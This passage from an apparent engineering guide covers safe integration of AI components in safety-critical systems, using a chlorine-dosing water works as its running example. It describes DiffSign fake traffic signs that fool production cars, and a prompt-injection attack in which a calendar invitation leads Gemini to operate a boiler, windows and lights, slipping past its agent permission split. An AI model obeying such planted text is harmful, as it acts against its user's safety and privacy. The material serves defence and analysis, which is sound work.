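In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had much more success against production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that a recognition model classifies as traffic signs.

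They tested two cars from unnamed leading brands. One car couldn't recognise stop signs at all, so they concentrated on a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign and also tested a fake "children crossing" sign. They drove past the fake sign ten times in each scenario, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars recognised the fake sign in 97% of runs.

This result extends the NDSS study more than it contradicts it, because the earlier team tested existing attacks and DiffSign is a new one, designed to work on models its makers hadn't seen. An older attack called SIB fooled the model it was built for in 98.6% of simulated cases, but most of the other models in less than 5%. DiffSign's success rate averaged 82.7% across eight models.

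The 97% figure comes from an experimenter in the back seat watching the cars' displays. It doesn't show that either car slowed down. The team tested stopping in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older fakes. The main reason was the distance at which the model could recognise each sign. In a separate outdoor test, it recognised DiffSign from as far as 30 metres but SIB from only about 15, which may be too late to affect the car's decision.

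The disguise was also imperfect. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought they might see such a picture in daily life. A driver might notice the poster but would have no particular reason to connect it with the car's behaviour.

Other recent studies still provide more evidence about models than about cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches that cover only the edge of a sign. The patches were less successful at greater distances, but this may be partly because the researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, used a small test vehicle and measured how much printed patches lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign. This does not establish whether a car would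 drive past the sign.

Software that looks for suspicious patches can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop. Ma and colleagues tried a defence called NutNet, which cut DiffSign's success rate to 44% but also cut the detection of real signs to 4%. Another defence, NAPGuard, left detection of real signs at 97%, but 83% of attacks still succeeded. A vendor who advertises protection against adversarial inputs should therefore report both how often attacks still succeed and how often the system still recognises genuine inputs.

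### How a calendar invitation turned on a boiler

Injected text is the easiest of these inputs to make because the attacker needs only ordinary language. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that it can also move physical equipment. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant, using their own accounts and a flat with internet-connected appliances.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. The instructions enter the conversation only when the victim asks Gemini what is in the calendar and Gemini reads the title along with the other events. The instructions are to wait until the victim says something like "thank you" and then operate an appliance. When the victim thanked Gemini, it turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation.

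The delay got around one of Google's existing protections. Gemini uses a central model that plans the work and separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. The calendar agent isn't allowed to start the home agent, but the central model is, and it receives whatever the calendar agent reports. By the time the user said "thank you", the central model had already received the attacker's instructions, and it treated them as the user's wishes.

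The attack needs little more than the victim's email address, provided the calendar accepts invitations from the sender. But the planted text takes effect only when the user asks about calendar events, and even then it may fail, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses a version of the attack that starts a video call.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google then added requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google says it validated these changes through extensive internal testing, so the evidence that they work comes from Google itself. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

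Nassi and colleagues rated the risk from opening the windows as critical, because somebody could photograph the resident at home without consent, and the risk from the boiler as high. They estimated that five defences together would reduce these risks to medium and low. An attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of GPUs, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. These are the researchers' own scores rather than measurements, and AI models that help attackers write and test prompts could shorten the time.

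The assistant at the water works has no connection to the controller, so the same attack couldn't start a pump, but it could change the assistant's answers. A contractor who can add notes to the maintenance records could include an instruction to report that the trip has passed its test. The next person to ask about the trip would get that answer from the works' own system, with nothing to show that it came from the contractor.

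### Comparing the defences

No single defence covers all three kinds of input.

| Defence | False sensor data | Altered scene | Injected text | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Reveal a difference unless the attacker reaches them all | Help if the second source isn't a camera | Let staff check an answer against an instrument | A shared gateway, database or supplier |
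| Physical plausibility checks | Catch impossible values and sudden changes | Catch a 5 km/h limit on a motorway | Catch answers that contradict the plant data | False data that changes slowly or obeys the physics |
| Authenticated data | Stops changes on the way from the sensor | No help | Little help, because the sender may be genuine | A false reading at the source, or a stolen key |
| Separating text from authority to act | No help | Helps only if the scene contains written instructions | Stops text from operating equipment by itself | A person who believes or approves the output |

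### Making sensors independent

Three sensors are not independent if their readings all pass through one gateway, because an attacker who controls the gateway can shift all three by the same amount. The same applies if the check uses readings from a historian that the attacker can edit. An engineer should trace each reading's path from the probe to the check and mark every device that two or more paths share.

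The cheapest way to get an independent reading at the water works is for an operator to test a water sample by hand. If this happens once in an eight-hour shift, an attack could go unnoticed for up to eight hours, long enough for 4,000 cubic metres of underdosed water to leave the works at 500 cubic metres an hour. A fourth sensor, wired to its own display and alarm instead of the network, would shorten the delay to minutes. Ideally it would come from a different manufacturer and use a different measuring method, so that a single flaw could not affect all four sensors.

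A map of speed limits can serve as a car's second source. It would conflict with a reading of 5 km/h on a motorway, but also with a correct reading of a temporary limit at roadworks. Somebody has to decide in advance which source the car should follow when they disagree, and the safe answer may differ between types of sign.

### Checking readings against the physics

A plausibility check compares a reading with what else is known about the process. Suppose the works adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre and 1.0 remains at the sensors, so the water normally uses up 1.0. If an attacker raises all three readings by 0.6, the water appears to use up only 0.4. The residual test misses this, but a check on chlorine use would flag it, although a sudden large improvement in the river water could cause the same drop.

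To get past that check, the attacker could raise the readings by 0.01 a day. After 60 days the error would be 0.6, and the change would look like a seasonal improvement in the river. No limit on sudden changes would catch a drift this slow, but the works could compare the trend with hand-tested samples and with the same months in earlier years.

Operators can also test the sensors, for example by raising the dose by 0.3 milligrams per litre for an hour and checking whether the readings rise after the usual delay. Replayed data from last week won't show the rise, so the test can reveal that kind of attack. It will miss an attacker who adds 0.6 to the live readings, because those still rise as expected.

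A strict check can also do harm. During a storm, the true readings may be unlike any in the records, and a check that rejects them would deprive the dosing model of good data when the water is changing fastest. Hatami and colleagues argue that detection alone should not decide what a safety-critical system does, partly because of the harm false alarms can cause. At the works, an operator should check the instrument before anyone concludes that an implausible reading is false.

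### What authentication proves

A sensor can attach a code to each reading, calculated from the reading and a secret key. The receiving computer recalculates the code with its own copy of the key and rejects the reading if the codes differ. Each reading also needs a timestamp or running number; otherwise an attacker could record a valid message and send it again later.

This would stop somebody on the network from adding 0.6 to a reading, but it wouldn't stop somebody from moving the probe from the pipe to a bucket of stronger chlorine solution. The sensor would then send an authenticated, accurate measurement of the wrong water. A fake road sign would also get through, because the camera's image of it is genuine. The calendar invitation in the Gemini attack was also genuine, sent from a real account.

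Many older sensors can't calculate such a code. The usual compromise is a small gateway that adds it for them, but the gateway also adds a valid code to any readings altered or inserted on the wire between it and the sensor. The gateway therefore belongs inside the same locked cabinet as the sensor's electronics.

People also need a way to check that messages are genuine. Hatami and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a cloned voice to impersonate an operator, or generate convincing evidence to persuade a person to approve an unsafe action. If a caller who sounds like the plant manager asks for a lower dose, the operator should hang up and ring the manager's known number. This takes a minute and doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake.

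### Keeping text away from the authority to act

A language model can't separate data from commands as reliably as ordinary software can, because it receives the user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text. Filters can catch some attacks. For example, Nassi and colleagues suggest checking for the @ sign that calls up another Gemini agent. But an attacker who learns of a filter will look for wording that avoids it.

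A firmer approach is to enforce the rule in the software around the model. Once the assistant has read material from an outside source, that software can block any action in the conversation unless a person confirms it. A planted sentence may still change what the assistant proposes, but it can't trigger an action without that confirmation. The limits on what a component may command, covered in a later section, still apply if the person confirms something foolish.

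Confirmation works badly when people have to give it constantly. An operator who approves 50 harmless requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too. The works should ask for confirmation rarely, and the screen should show the exact action and the document that prompted it. The assistant's own summary would be no use, because the attacker may have influenced it.

Nassi and colleagues also propose running a request twice, with and without the outside material, and asking the user to confirm if the results differ. This makes sense for actions, since a request to list the week's meetings shouldn't open a window in either run. But it doesn't work for answers. If somebody asks whether the trip is due for a test, the answer should depend on the maintenance records, so the two runs will differ even when nobody has planted anything.

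For the assistant at the water works, the better protection is the rule that staff read the state of the trip from the original records, which is easier to follow if the record appears beside every answer. If the contractor's note contains an instruction to the assistant, the technician will see a strange sentence where the test result should be. But if the contractor has typed in a false result, the record will look normal, and the technician can find out only by going to the trip and testing it.

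## Connecting the component without creating new faults

Even if every chlorine reading at the water works is true and every message comes from its real sender, the dosing model can recommend a bad dose because an installer connected it to the wrong reading. Its recommendation can also reach the operator's screen an hour late. Firewalls and signatures don't prevent these faults, because no attack is involved. Engineers find them by tracing the data from the pipe to the operator, and by deliberately causing failures before the component goes into use.

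### Seven faults that need no attacker

A tag, in the first row, is the name under which the historian stores a reading.

| Fault | Example at the water works | Sign that reveals it | Test before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or tag | The flow meter reports litres per second, but the model expects cubic metres per hour | The model's input differs from the meter's own display | Put each sensor in a known condition and read the value at the model's input |
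| Stale data | A link freezes and the model keeps receiving the last reading | An old timestamp, or a value that never varies | Unplug each sensor and check that the recommendation disappears |
| Missed deadline | A nightly backup slows the model's server | Recommendations arrive late or at irregular intervals | Load the server heavily and record the slowest answer |
| Silent vendor update | The vendor renames a field in the model's output | A new version number, or new answers to the reference inputs | Send the screen output with missing and renamed fields |
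| Drift | The works starts to draw from a different river | A growing error against hand-tested samples | Shift recorded data gradually and time how long the drift alarm takes |
| Disabled protection | An installer bypasses the trip and forgets to restore it | A bypass in the log with no end time | Give the trip's analyser a strong test solution after all other work is finished, and check that the pump stops |
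| Unclear handover | The model stops, and each of two operators thinks the other is setting the dose | A long gap between the alarm and the first manual action | Disconnect the model during a night-shift drill and time the response |

A check for impossible values would catch the Fahrenheit probe described earlier, but not this flow meter. A flow of 500 cubic metres an hour is about 139 litres per second. If the model takes 139 as cubic metres an hour, the value is wrong but plausible for a quiet night.

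Wrong tags can look just as plausible. Suppose the works also measures chlorine where water leaves its storage tank, and the reading there is usually 0.8 milligrams per litre, compared with 1.0 after dosing. An installer who mixes up the two tags might not notice for months. Checking the drawings may not help, because they may contain the same mistake. The installer could find out by dipping one probe in a solution of known strength and seeing which of the model's inputs changes.

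Stale data is hard to recognize from the values alone. Real sensors fluctuate slightly, so a reading that stays at exactly 1.00 all day is suspicious. But many data historians save space by recording a value only when it changes by more than a set amount, so an unchanging value can also be normal. The running number that guards against replayed messages helps tell the two cases apart, because it increases even when the reading doesn't. The timestamp should come from the sensor, because if a gateway adds it when forwarding a message, an hour-old reading looks new.

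The average response time is a poor guide to whether a model will meet its deadlines. If the model answers in one second 999 times out of 1,000 and takes 20 minutes once, the average is 2.2 seconds. At one recommendation every five minutes, the slow answer comes about twice a week, and 167 cubic metres of water pass while the operator waits. The screen should show the age of the readings behind each recommendation and remove the recommendation when the readings are too old.

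A renamed field is dangerous if the display program keeps the previous value when a new one is missing. The operator then sees yesterday's dose, with no sign that anything has changed. The acceptance procedure for new model versions wouldn't catch this if the vendor updated only the software around the model, so the works should test those updates too.

### Two kinds of drift

In one kind of drift, the inputs move outside the range of the training data. If the warmest water in the training records was 24 degrees and the river reaches 26, the works can raise an alarm without knowing the right dose.

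In the other kind, the readings look familiar but the right dose has changed. Suppose a new factory upstream releases ammonia, which reacts with chlorine. None of the model's inputs measures ammonia directly. Staff will see the problem only when the chlorine remaining in hand-tested samples falls below what the model's dose should have produced, so they need to take those samples often enough to notice the drop.

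Quarterly retraining may not fix this. Once operators routinely accept the model's recommendations, most of the doses in the historian are doses the model recommended, and a new version trained to imitate them will repeat the old one's mistakes. The vendor should train on the chlorine level each dose produced, and the works should record which doses its operators chose independently.

Testing before operation can show whether the drift alarm works and how much underdosed water would leave the plant before it sounded, though it can't predict what the river will be like in three years.

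### The Uber crash in Tempe

A disabled protection and a poor handover contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

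The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

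The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the operator received no warning. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. With 0.2 seconds left, it was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

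Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's set-up disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. The two companies said this was because the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not decide which system's command should take priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

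That left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

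The table separates the perception errors from the faults in how Uber put the system together. The division is not NTSB's own.

| Fault | Kind | Uber's change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Perception | New software that labelled her correctly in a simulation |
| No allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk | Prediction | The system can now predict such a crossing |
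| A new label erased earlier positions | Integration of perception and prediction | The system keeps the positions |
| One second without braking or a warning | Integration with the brakes | Uber removed the delay |
| No hard braking merely to soften an impact | Integration with the brakes | The system brakes hard anyway |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Disabled protection | It stays on |
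| One operator, rarely checked | Handover | Two operators, and a camera that detects inattention |

The third row is the most useful for other engineers. Any classifier's output will sometimes be ambiguous between two labels, and the software that receives it should be able to handle that. Here, uncertainty about what the object was left the software unable to predict where it was going.

Before Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it resolved the conflict between the two braking systems by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash, so a long record of ordinary driving was no substitute for a deliberate test. Uber already used motorised dummies to train its operators on a closed course. Moving one across the path of a car under the system's control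 could have exposed several of these faults.

### The San Francisco power cut

A handover can also fail because too many machines need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that the requests piled up and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks when its service was newer and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates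 the service, said it was looking into the incident.

According to Waymo, its cars could handle unlit traffic signals, but its confirmation procedure had not kept up with the size of the fleet. A test with one car at one unlit junction would not have revealed this problem. If 20 employees can each answer one request a minute and 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting.

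The water works has a similar problem on a smaller scale. During a storm, the operator who is supposed to check the model's recommendations is also dealing with blocked screens, pump alarms and phone calls. A handover drill on a calm afternoon is a poor test of whether the operator will have time for those checks.

### What developers' bug reports add

Two incidents are too few to show which integration faults are common. Developers record many software faults in public repositories, and two research teams have sorted such records by cause.

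*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng et al., 2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects for AI-controlled robots. The most common cause was assigning the wrong value to a variable (19.66%), followed by missing or misused access checks (18.64%) and misuse of an API, the interface through which one program calls another (14.01%). Only about 13% of the bugs had causes specific to AI robots, such as a simulation that didn't match the real world.

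These specialised causes were behind only a minority of the physical problems. The study lists 42 cases of collisions or conflicts, in simulation or in reality, and about 35 of them had ordinary causes. Incorrect assignment alone produced 16. The counts differ slightly between the paper's tables, but not enough to change this conclusion.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines faults in AI agents, in which a language model plans a series of steps and calls other software to carry them out. The study analysed a sample of 385 from 13,602 bug-related reports and code changes collected from 40 repositories. Of the 361 causes identified, 28.0% were mismatches between the data one part produced and the data another expected, 21.9% were changes in outside software libraries, and 11.6% were changes in how a program must communicate with its language model.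 In one case, an update to OpenAI's client software removed support for a time-limit setting, and requests from the agent framework AutoGen began to fail.

Those requests failed visibly, but in 29 cases the cause was software that lost or obscured information about an error as it passed between parts. At a plant, such a fault could leave an operator's screen looking normal despite the error.

The mechanisms in these studies probably apply to industrial plants, but the percentages may not. Shah and colleagues caution that public repositories may not represent industrial systems, and Liao and colleagues left out closed-source robots such as Tesla's Optimus. The way both teams selected bugs also affects the percentages. Shah and colleagues filtered out user mistakes such as an incorrect set-up, which is what an engineer at a water works is looking for. Liao and colleagues kept only bugs that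 they could reproduce or that came with clear evidence of how to reproduce them, so their sample is less likely to include a timing fault that appears once a month.

No repository would contain a report of the Fahrenheit probe either, because the fault was in one pipe at one site. An assessor can use the two studies to decide what to test, but can't calculate a failure rate from them, because they count reports rather than hours of operation.

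### Why most alarms can be false

Monitoring can catch faults that tests miss, but operators have to believe the alarms. Suppose a program checks the dosing model's inputs and output every five minutes, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real fault. The program detects 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. Over 10,000 checks, the works can expect:

Real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

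False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

Share of alarms that are real: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) = about 1 in 102

Running 10,000 checks takes about 35 days, so operators would see roughly three alarms a day but only one real alarm every five weeks, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 99% detection.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the program detected every fault, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, making about one alarm in 11 real. The works could also add a second check of the same quality and raise an alarm only when both agree. If their errors were independent, about half the alarms would be real, but the two checks together would miss 2% of faults instead of 1%. Their errors would not be independent if both checks read the same sensor.

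Uber added a one-second delay to deal with false alarms, but this was a bad solution because the car had no time to spare and the operator heard no warning. The works usually has a few minutes to respond. The first alarm can prompt the operator to test a water sample while dosing continues, so a false alarm leads to only one extra test. If the next two checks also fail, the program can sound a louder alarm.

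### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

In February, the analyst firm Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggests the cause could be "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal".

The announcement supports this with a hypothetical example in which a model that helps to balance a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions unnecessarily. Gartner gives no data, past incident or probability, and it doesn't say how much infrastructure would have to stop, or for how long, for the prediction to count as correct. The company also sells advice on this subject and refers clients to a longer report.

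The example describes a plausible mechanism. The incidents in Tempe and San Francisco show that badly integrated automation can kill someone or obstruct a city, but neither is evidence that a national shutdown will happen within two years, so engineers shouldn't use the forecast in risk calculations. Gartner's recommendations are sensible whether or not the forecast comes true: giving authorised operators a way to override the AI, testing updates on a detailed simulation of the plant, and keeping a way to return to the previous version.

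### Commissioning the chlorine model in four stages

The water works should connect the dosing model gradually, starting with no connection to the plant at all.

In the replay stage, engineers run the model on last year's records and compare its doses with those the operators chose. They have to give the model each reading only when it became available. If a laboratory result from 9 a.m. reached the data historian at 3 p.m., a replay that uses it at 9 a.m. gives the model information it would not have had. The records should include a storm and some days with broken sensors. Replay can't show how much chlorine would have remained under the model's doses, because the records only show what happened under the operators' doses.

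The next step is to test the component on a rig with a spare PLC, a copy of the historian and the operator's screen, and simulated sensors. Staff can safely freeze readings, delay answers, rename fields and pull out cables there. They should write down the correct response to each fault beforehand, for example that the recommendation disappears within ten minutes of the last turbidity reading. Otherwise they may accept whatever happens as correct. The rig can't reveal a mistake in the plant's own wiring, so they need to repeat the unit and tag tests on site.

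The model then runs on live data in observe-only mode, alongside the operators. Two weeks may be enough for a routine update, but a first installation should run for at least three months and through at least one storm. Engineers take a water sample whenever the model and the operator differ by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre. They also count the alarms, since the false alarm rate on real data may differ greatly from the vendor's figure. The assurance case covers how much reliability a clean trial can prove.

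In limited use, operators start to see the recommendation. At first they see it only on day shifts, when two people are present, and only in conditions that the trial covered. If the river was between 6 and 16 degrees during the trial, the screen shows no recommendation when the river is outside that range. Operators write down their own dose before looking at the model's. If the two differ by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre, they ask a colleague to check. This takes a minute, keeps operators in practice, and produces the independent records the works needs to detect drift.

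The works can then relax these limits one at a time, so that if something goes wrong, staff know which change to reverse. If the works later switches to another river, the model should go back to observe-only mode, because there will be no records of the new water to replay.

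## Limiting the damage when the component is wrong or captured

The commissioning trial shows how the dosing model behaves in water conditions it has already encountered, but not what it will recommend after an intruder takes over its server or during a flood unlike any on record. Engineers therefore set a stricter requirement that the plant stay safe whatever the AI component outputs. They then don't need to predict the error or know whether an attacker caused it.

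A faulty or captured component might set a slightly wrong dose, but it could also send the highest or lowest value its connection can carry, swing between the two every few seconds, freeze, or send nothing. For each case, an engineer at the water works asks what would prevent harm if the component, and everything it can change, worked against the plant.

### What has to be independent

The rule holds only if the component can't alter anything the protection depends on. The trip meets this condition, but a dose limit stored on the model's server doesn't, because an intruder on that server could change both the dose and the limit.

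*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that limits how much of a control system must be trusted. It assumes that an attacker can take complete control of the computer that runs a machine. A separate hardware timer regularly restarts the computer from a read-only copy of its software, which removes the intruder for a while. After each restart, the computer keeps its outside connections off and calculates how long the machine would stay safe under the worst possible commands. It schedules the next restart within that period, allowing for the time a restart takes, and only then reconnects. If the machine is already too close to danger, a simple safety controller first moves it to a safer state.

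The method relies on physical inertia, since even an attacker with full control can't heat a warehouse instantly. The team tested it on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse temperature controller, and expects it to reduce availability very little in slow processes. But it works only if the attacker can't reach the timer, the stored software or the physical sensors and actuators. The guarantee fails if somebody jams a sensor, and a restart doesn't repair the flaw that let the intruder in.

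### Letting data out without letting commands in

The first layer of protection is the network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in 2026 by the UK's NCSC and seven partner agencies, advises owners to start every connection from inside the plant, so that the plant has no ports open to outsiders. For data that other systems need, it recommends keeping a copy of the historian in a buffer zone and updating it from the plant through a one-way transfer. At the water works, the dosing model would read from a copy in the exchange zone.

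A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware, so a mistake in the settings can't reopen the return path. NCSC cautions that a diode doesn't check the content of the data. It also advises against installing one diode in each direction with software between them to handle whatever arrives, because that lets untrusted content in.

A diode prevents the dosing model from sending its recommendation back into the control zone. The works can instead show the recommendation on a screen outside the zone and have the operator type in the dose. This is slower than an automatic link, but only a number that a person has read enters the zone.

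If the model has to command equipment itself, the return channel should carry only one number and a timestamp, and the receiving side should reject anything else. NCSC calls this a "known good" check because it lists what may pass instead of trying to recognise attacks. Some firewalls can also distinguish read commands from write commands, so the works could let a server read from the PLC but block all writes. NCSC generally advises against giving analytics systems any direct control over equipment. Thapa and colleagues use "bounded deployment" for AI that owners constrain in this way, with narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and a way to undo changes.

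### Limits on how much and how fast

Even a narrow channel can carry a harmful value, so the next layer restricts which values are allowed. Suppose the works lets the model control a small pump that the existing trip doesn't cover. The pump replaces the chlorine that treated water loses overnight in a storage tank. The tank holds 500 cubic metres of water with 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and the works has set the highest safe level at 4 milligrams per litre.

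Because 1 milligram per litre equals 1 gram per cubic metre, the tank can take this much extra chlorine before it reaches the limit:

500 × (4 − 1) = 1,500 grams

If the model wrongly orders 600 grams an hour more than the tank needs, the time available is:

1,500 ÷ 600 = 2.5 hours

If the pump can add no more than 120 grams an hour of excess, it is:

1,500 ÷ 120 = 12.5 hours

Suppose it takes four hours from the first wrong command until somebody notices and stops the pump.

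| | Excess of 600 g/h | Excess of 120 g/h |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in chlorine per hour | 1.2 mg/L | 0.24 mg/L |
| Time to reach 4 mg/L | 2.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Level after four hours | 5.8 mg/L | 1.96 mg/L |
| Operator's position | 1.5 hours too late | 8.5 hours to spare |

The calculation assumes that the chlorine mixes evenly at once, that none of it breaks down, and that no water enters or leaves. The last two assumptions are cautious. If 500 cubic metres an hour flowed through the tank, the excess of 600 grams would level off at 1.2 milligrams per litre, and the water would stay well below 4. Assuming even mixing understates the risk, because water near the inlet could pass the limit long before the average does.

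An attack can realistically go undetected for four hours. In April 2025, hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water ran out for four hours before anyone detected the attack, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). Nobody was in danger, mainly because of the size of the river. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) puts the extra flow at 497 litres a second, when the riverbed could have handled up to 20,000. Even fully open, the gate could release only about a fortieth of what the riverbed could handle, and no command could make it release more.

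The works can get the same kind of protection by buying a top-up pump that physically cannot deliver more than 120 grams an hour. A limit in the PLC's program would be cheaper and easier to adjust, but an intruder who can reprogram the PLC could remove it. Either limit would slow the correction of a real shortfall. If the tank has lost 0.5 milligrams per litre, replacing the missing 250 grams takes 25 minutes at 600 grams an hour and just over two hours at 120.

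For the main dose, the works can limit the rate of change as well as the value. If the dose can fall by no more than 0.1 milligrams per litre each hour, a command to halve it from 2.0 to 1.0 takes ten hours. But the same limit on increases would be harmful in a storm, when the water may need more chlorine quickly. Since the trip protects only against overdosing, it makes sense to allow fast rises but only slow falls. A patient attacker could still lower the dose step by step, so the works also needs a minimum dose.

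The PLC should apply these limits to every dose, including one that an operator types. Otherwise they disappear whenever the operator accepts bad advice.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Limits slow the damage, but a person or another system still has to stop it. The Simplex architecture does this automatically. Engineers first developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. The simple controller only has to keep the equipment safe, so it can do less than the advanced one (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

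The hard part is deciding when to switch. The monitor can't wait until the plant leaves its safe set, the range of conditions that cause no harm, because by then the simple controller may be unable to help. Engineers therefore work out a smaller recoverable set, which contains every condition from which the simple controller, starting immediately, would keep the plant safe. They also have to allow for what the AI could do before the switch takes effect. The AI may stay in charge only while this is true:

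every condition that the plant could reach during the detection and switching delay, under any AI output, lies inside the recoverable set

For the storage tank, the safe set is anything up to 4 milligrams per litre, looking only at overdosing. The simple controller stops the top-up pump. Suppose the chlorine left in the pipe then raises the level by another 0.1, so the recoverable set ends at 3.9. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, and detecting the problem and switching take half an hour, the monitor has to switch at:

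With an excess of 600 g/h: 3.9 − 0.1 − (1.2 × 0.5) = 3.2 milligrams per litre

With an excess of 120 g/h: 3.9 − 0.1 − (0.24 × 0.5) = 3.68 milligrams per litre

The AI can stay in control over a wider range with the smaller pump, because that pump can do less harm during the delay. A faster monitor would have the same effect.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) also calculates the margin as the largest change possible in one control step. Its condition for handing control back is stricter, requiring a margin of several steps. Without that gap, the plant could keep switching back and forth between controllers, which can itself make equipment unstable. For the tank, the works might require chlorine to fall below 1.5 and a person to check the model before it resumes control.

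### A test on a pendulum

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built such a system in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), around a small neural network that balances an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. They combined the angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the number reaches 1 and back to the network when it falls below 0.1. When a push made the network lose control of the pendulum, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which rebalanced it.

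The monitor also checks that the network's latest command is recent, and repeats this check every 2 milliseconds. A late command triggers a handover just as a dangerous position does, which matters because neural networks usually run on software with unpredictable delays. In 10,000 samples, the slowest complete cycle took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

The switching condition requires checking where the next command could send the pendulum, but Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks only where it is now. They omitted the prediction because timing was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The omission never caused a failure in their tests, but they still advise designers to account for the next command's effect. They also tested the edge of the recoverable region in simulation, varying the physical parameters by 5%, and found no condition that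 the monitor would wrongly accept as safe, though such sampling can't rule one out.

A small supervisory program kept the network and the monitor in separate compartments on the same chip. Sharing a chip saves weight in a drone or rover. The water works has room for a separate device, which would also protect against a flaw in the supervisory program or a failed power supply.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that a plant can be unsafe even if each of its controllers is safe, because components interact. Suppose the works fits a second top-up pump to the same tank, also with a limit of 120 grams an hour. Without exceeding their limits, the two pumps can together add 240 grams an hour, and the time to reach 4 milligrams per litre falls from 12.5 hours to 6.25. Mehmood and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for groups of robots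 by splitting each shared limit equally between neighbours, which here would mean 60 grams an hour for each pump.

### The fallback and its costs

The plant needs a fallback that can take over from the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI systems, and to add the AI's failures and ways to bypass it to existing safety procedures. For the main dose, the fallback could be a table of doses for each season and level of turbidity that engineers draw up from hand-tested records. Keeping the last recommended dose would be simpler, but that dose may be what caused the handover.

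Falling back to the table wastes some chlorine. If the table is cautious and gives 2.3 milligrams per litre where the model would have given 2.0, the works uses an extra 150 grams an hour, or 3.6 kilograms a day. A false handover therefore does little harm at the works, but in a vehicle it might mean braking hard in traffic, which could cause an accident.

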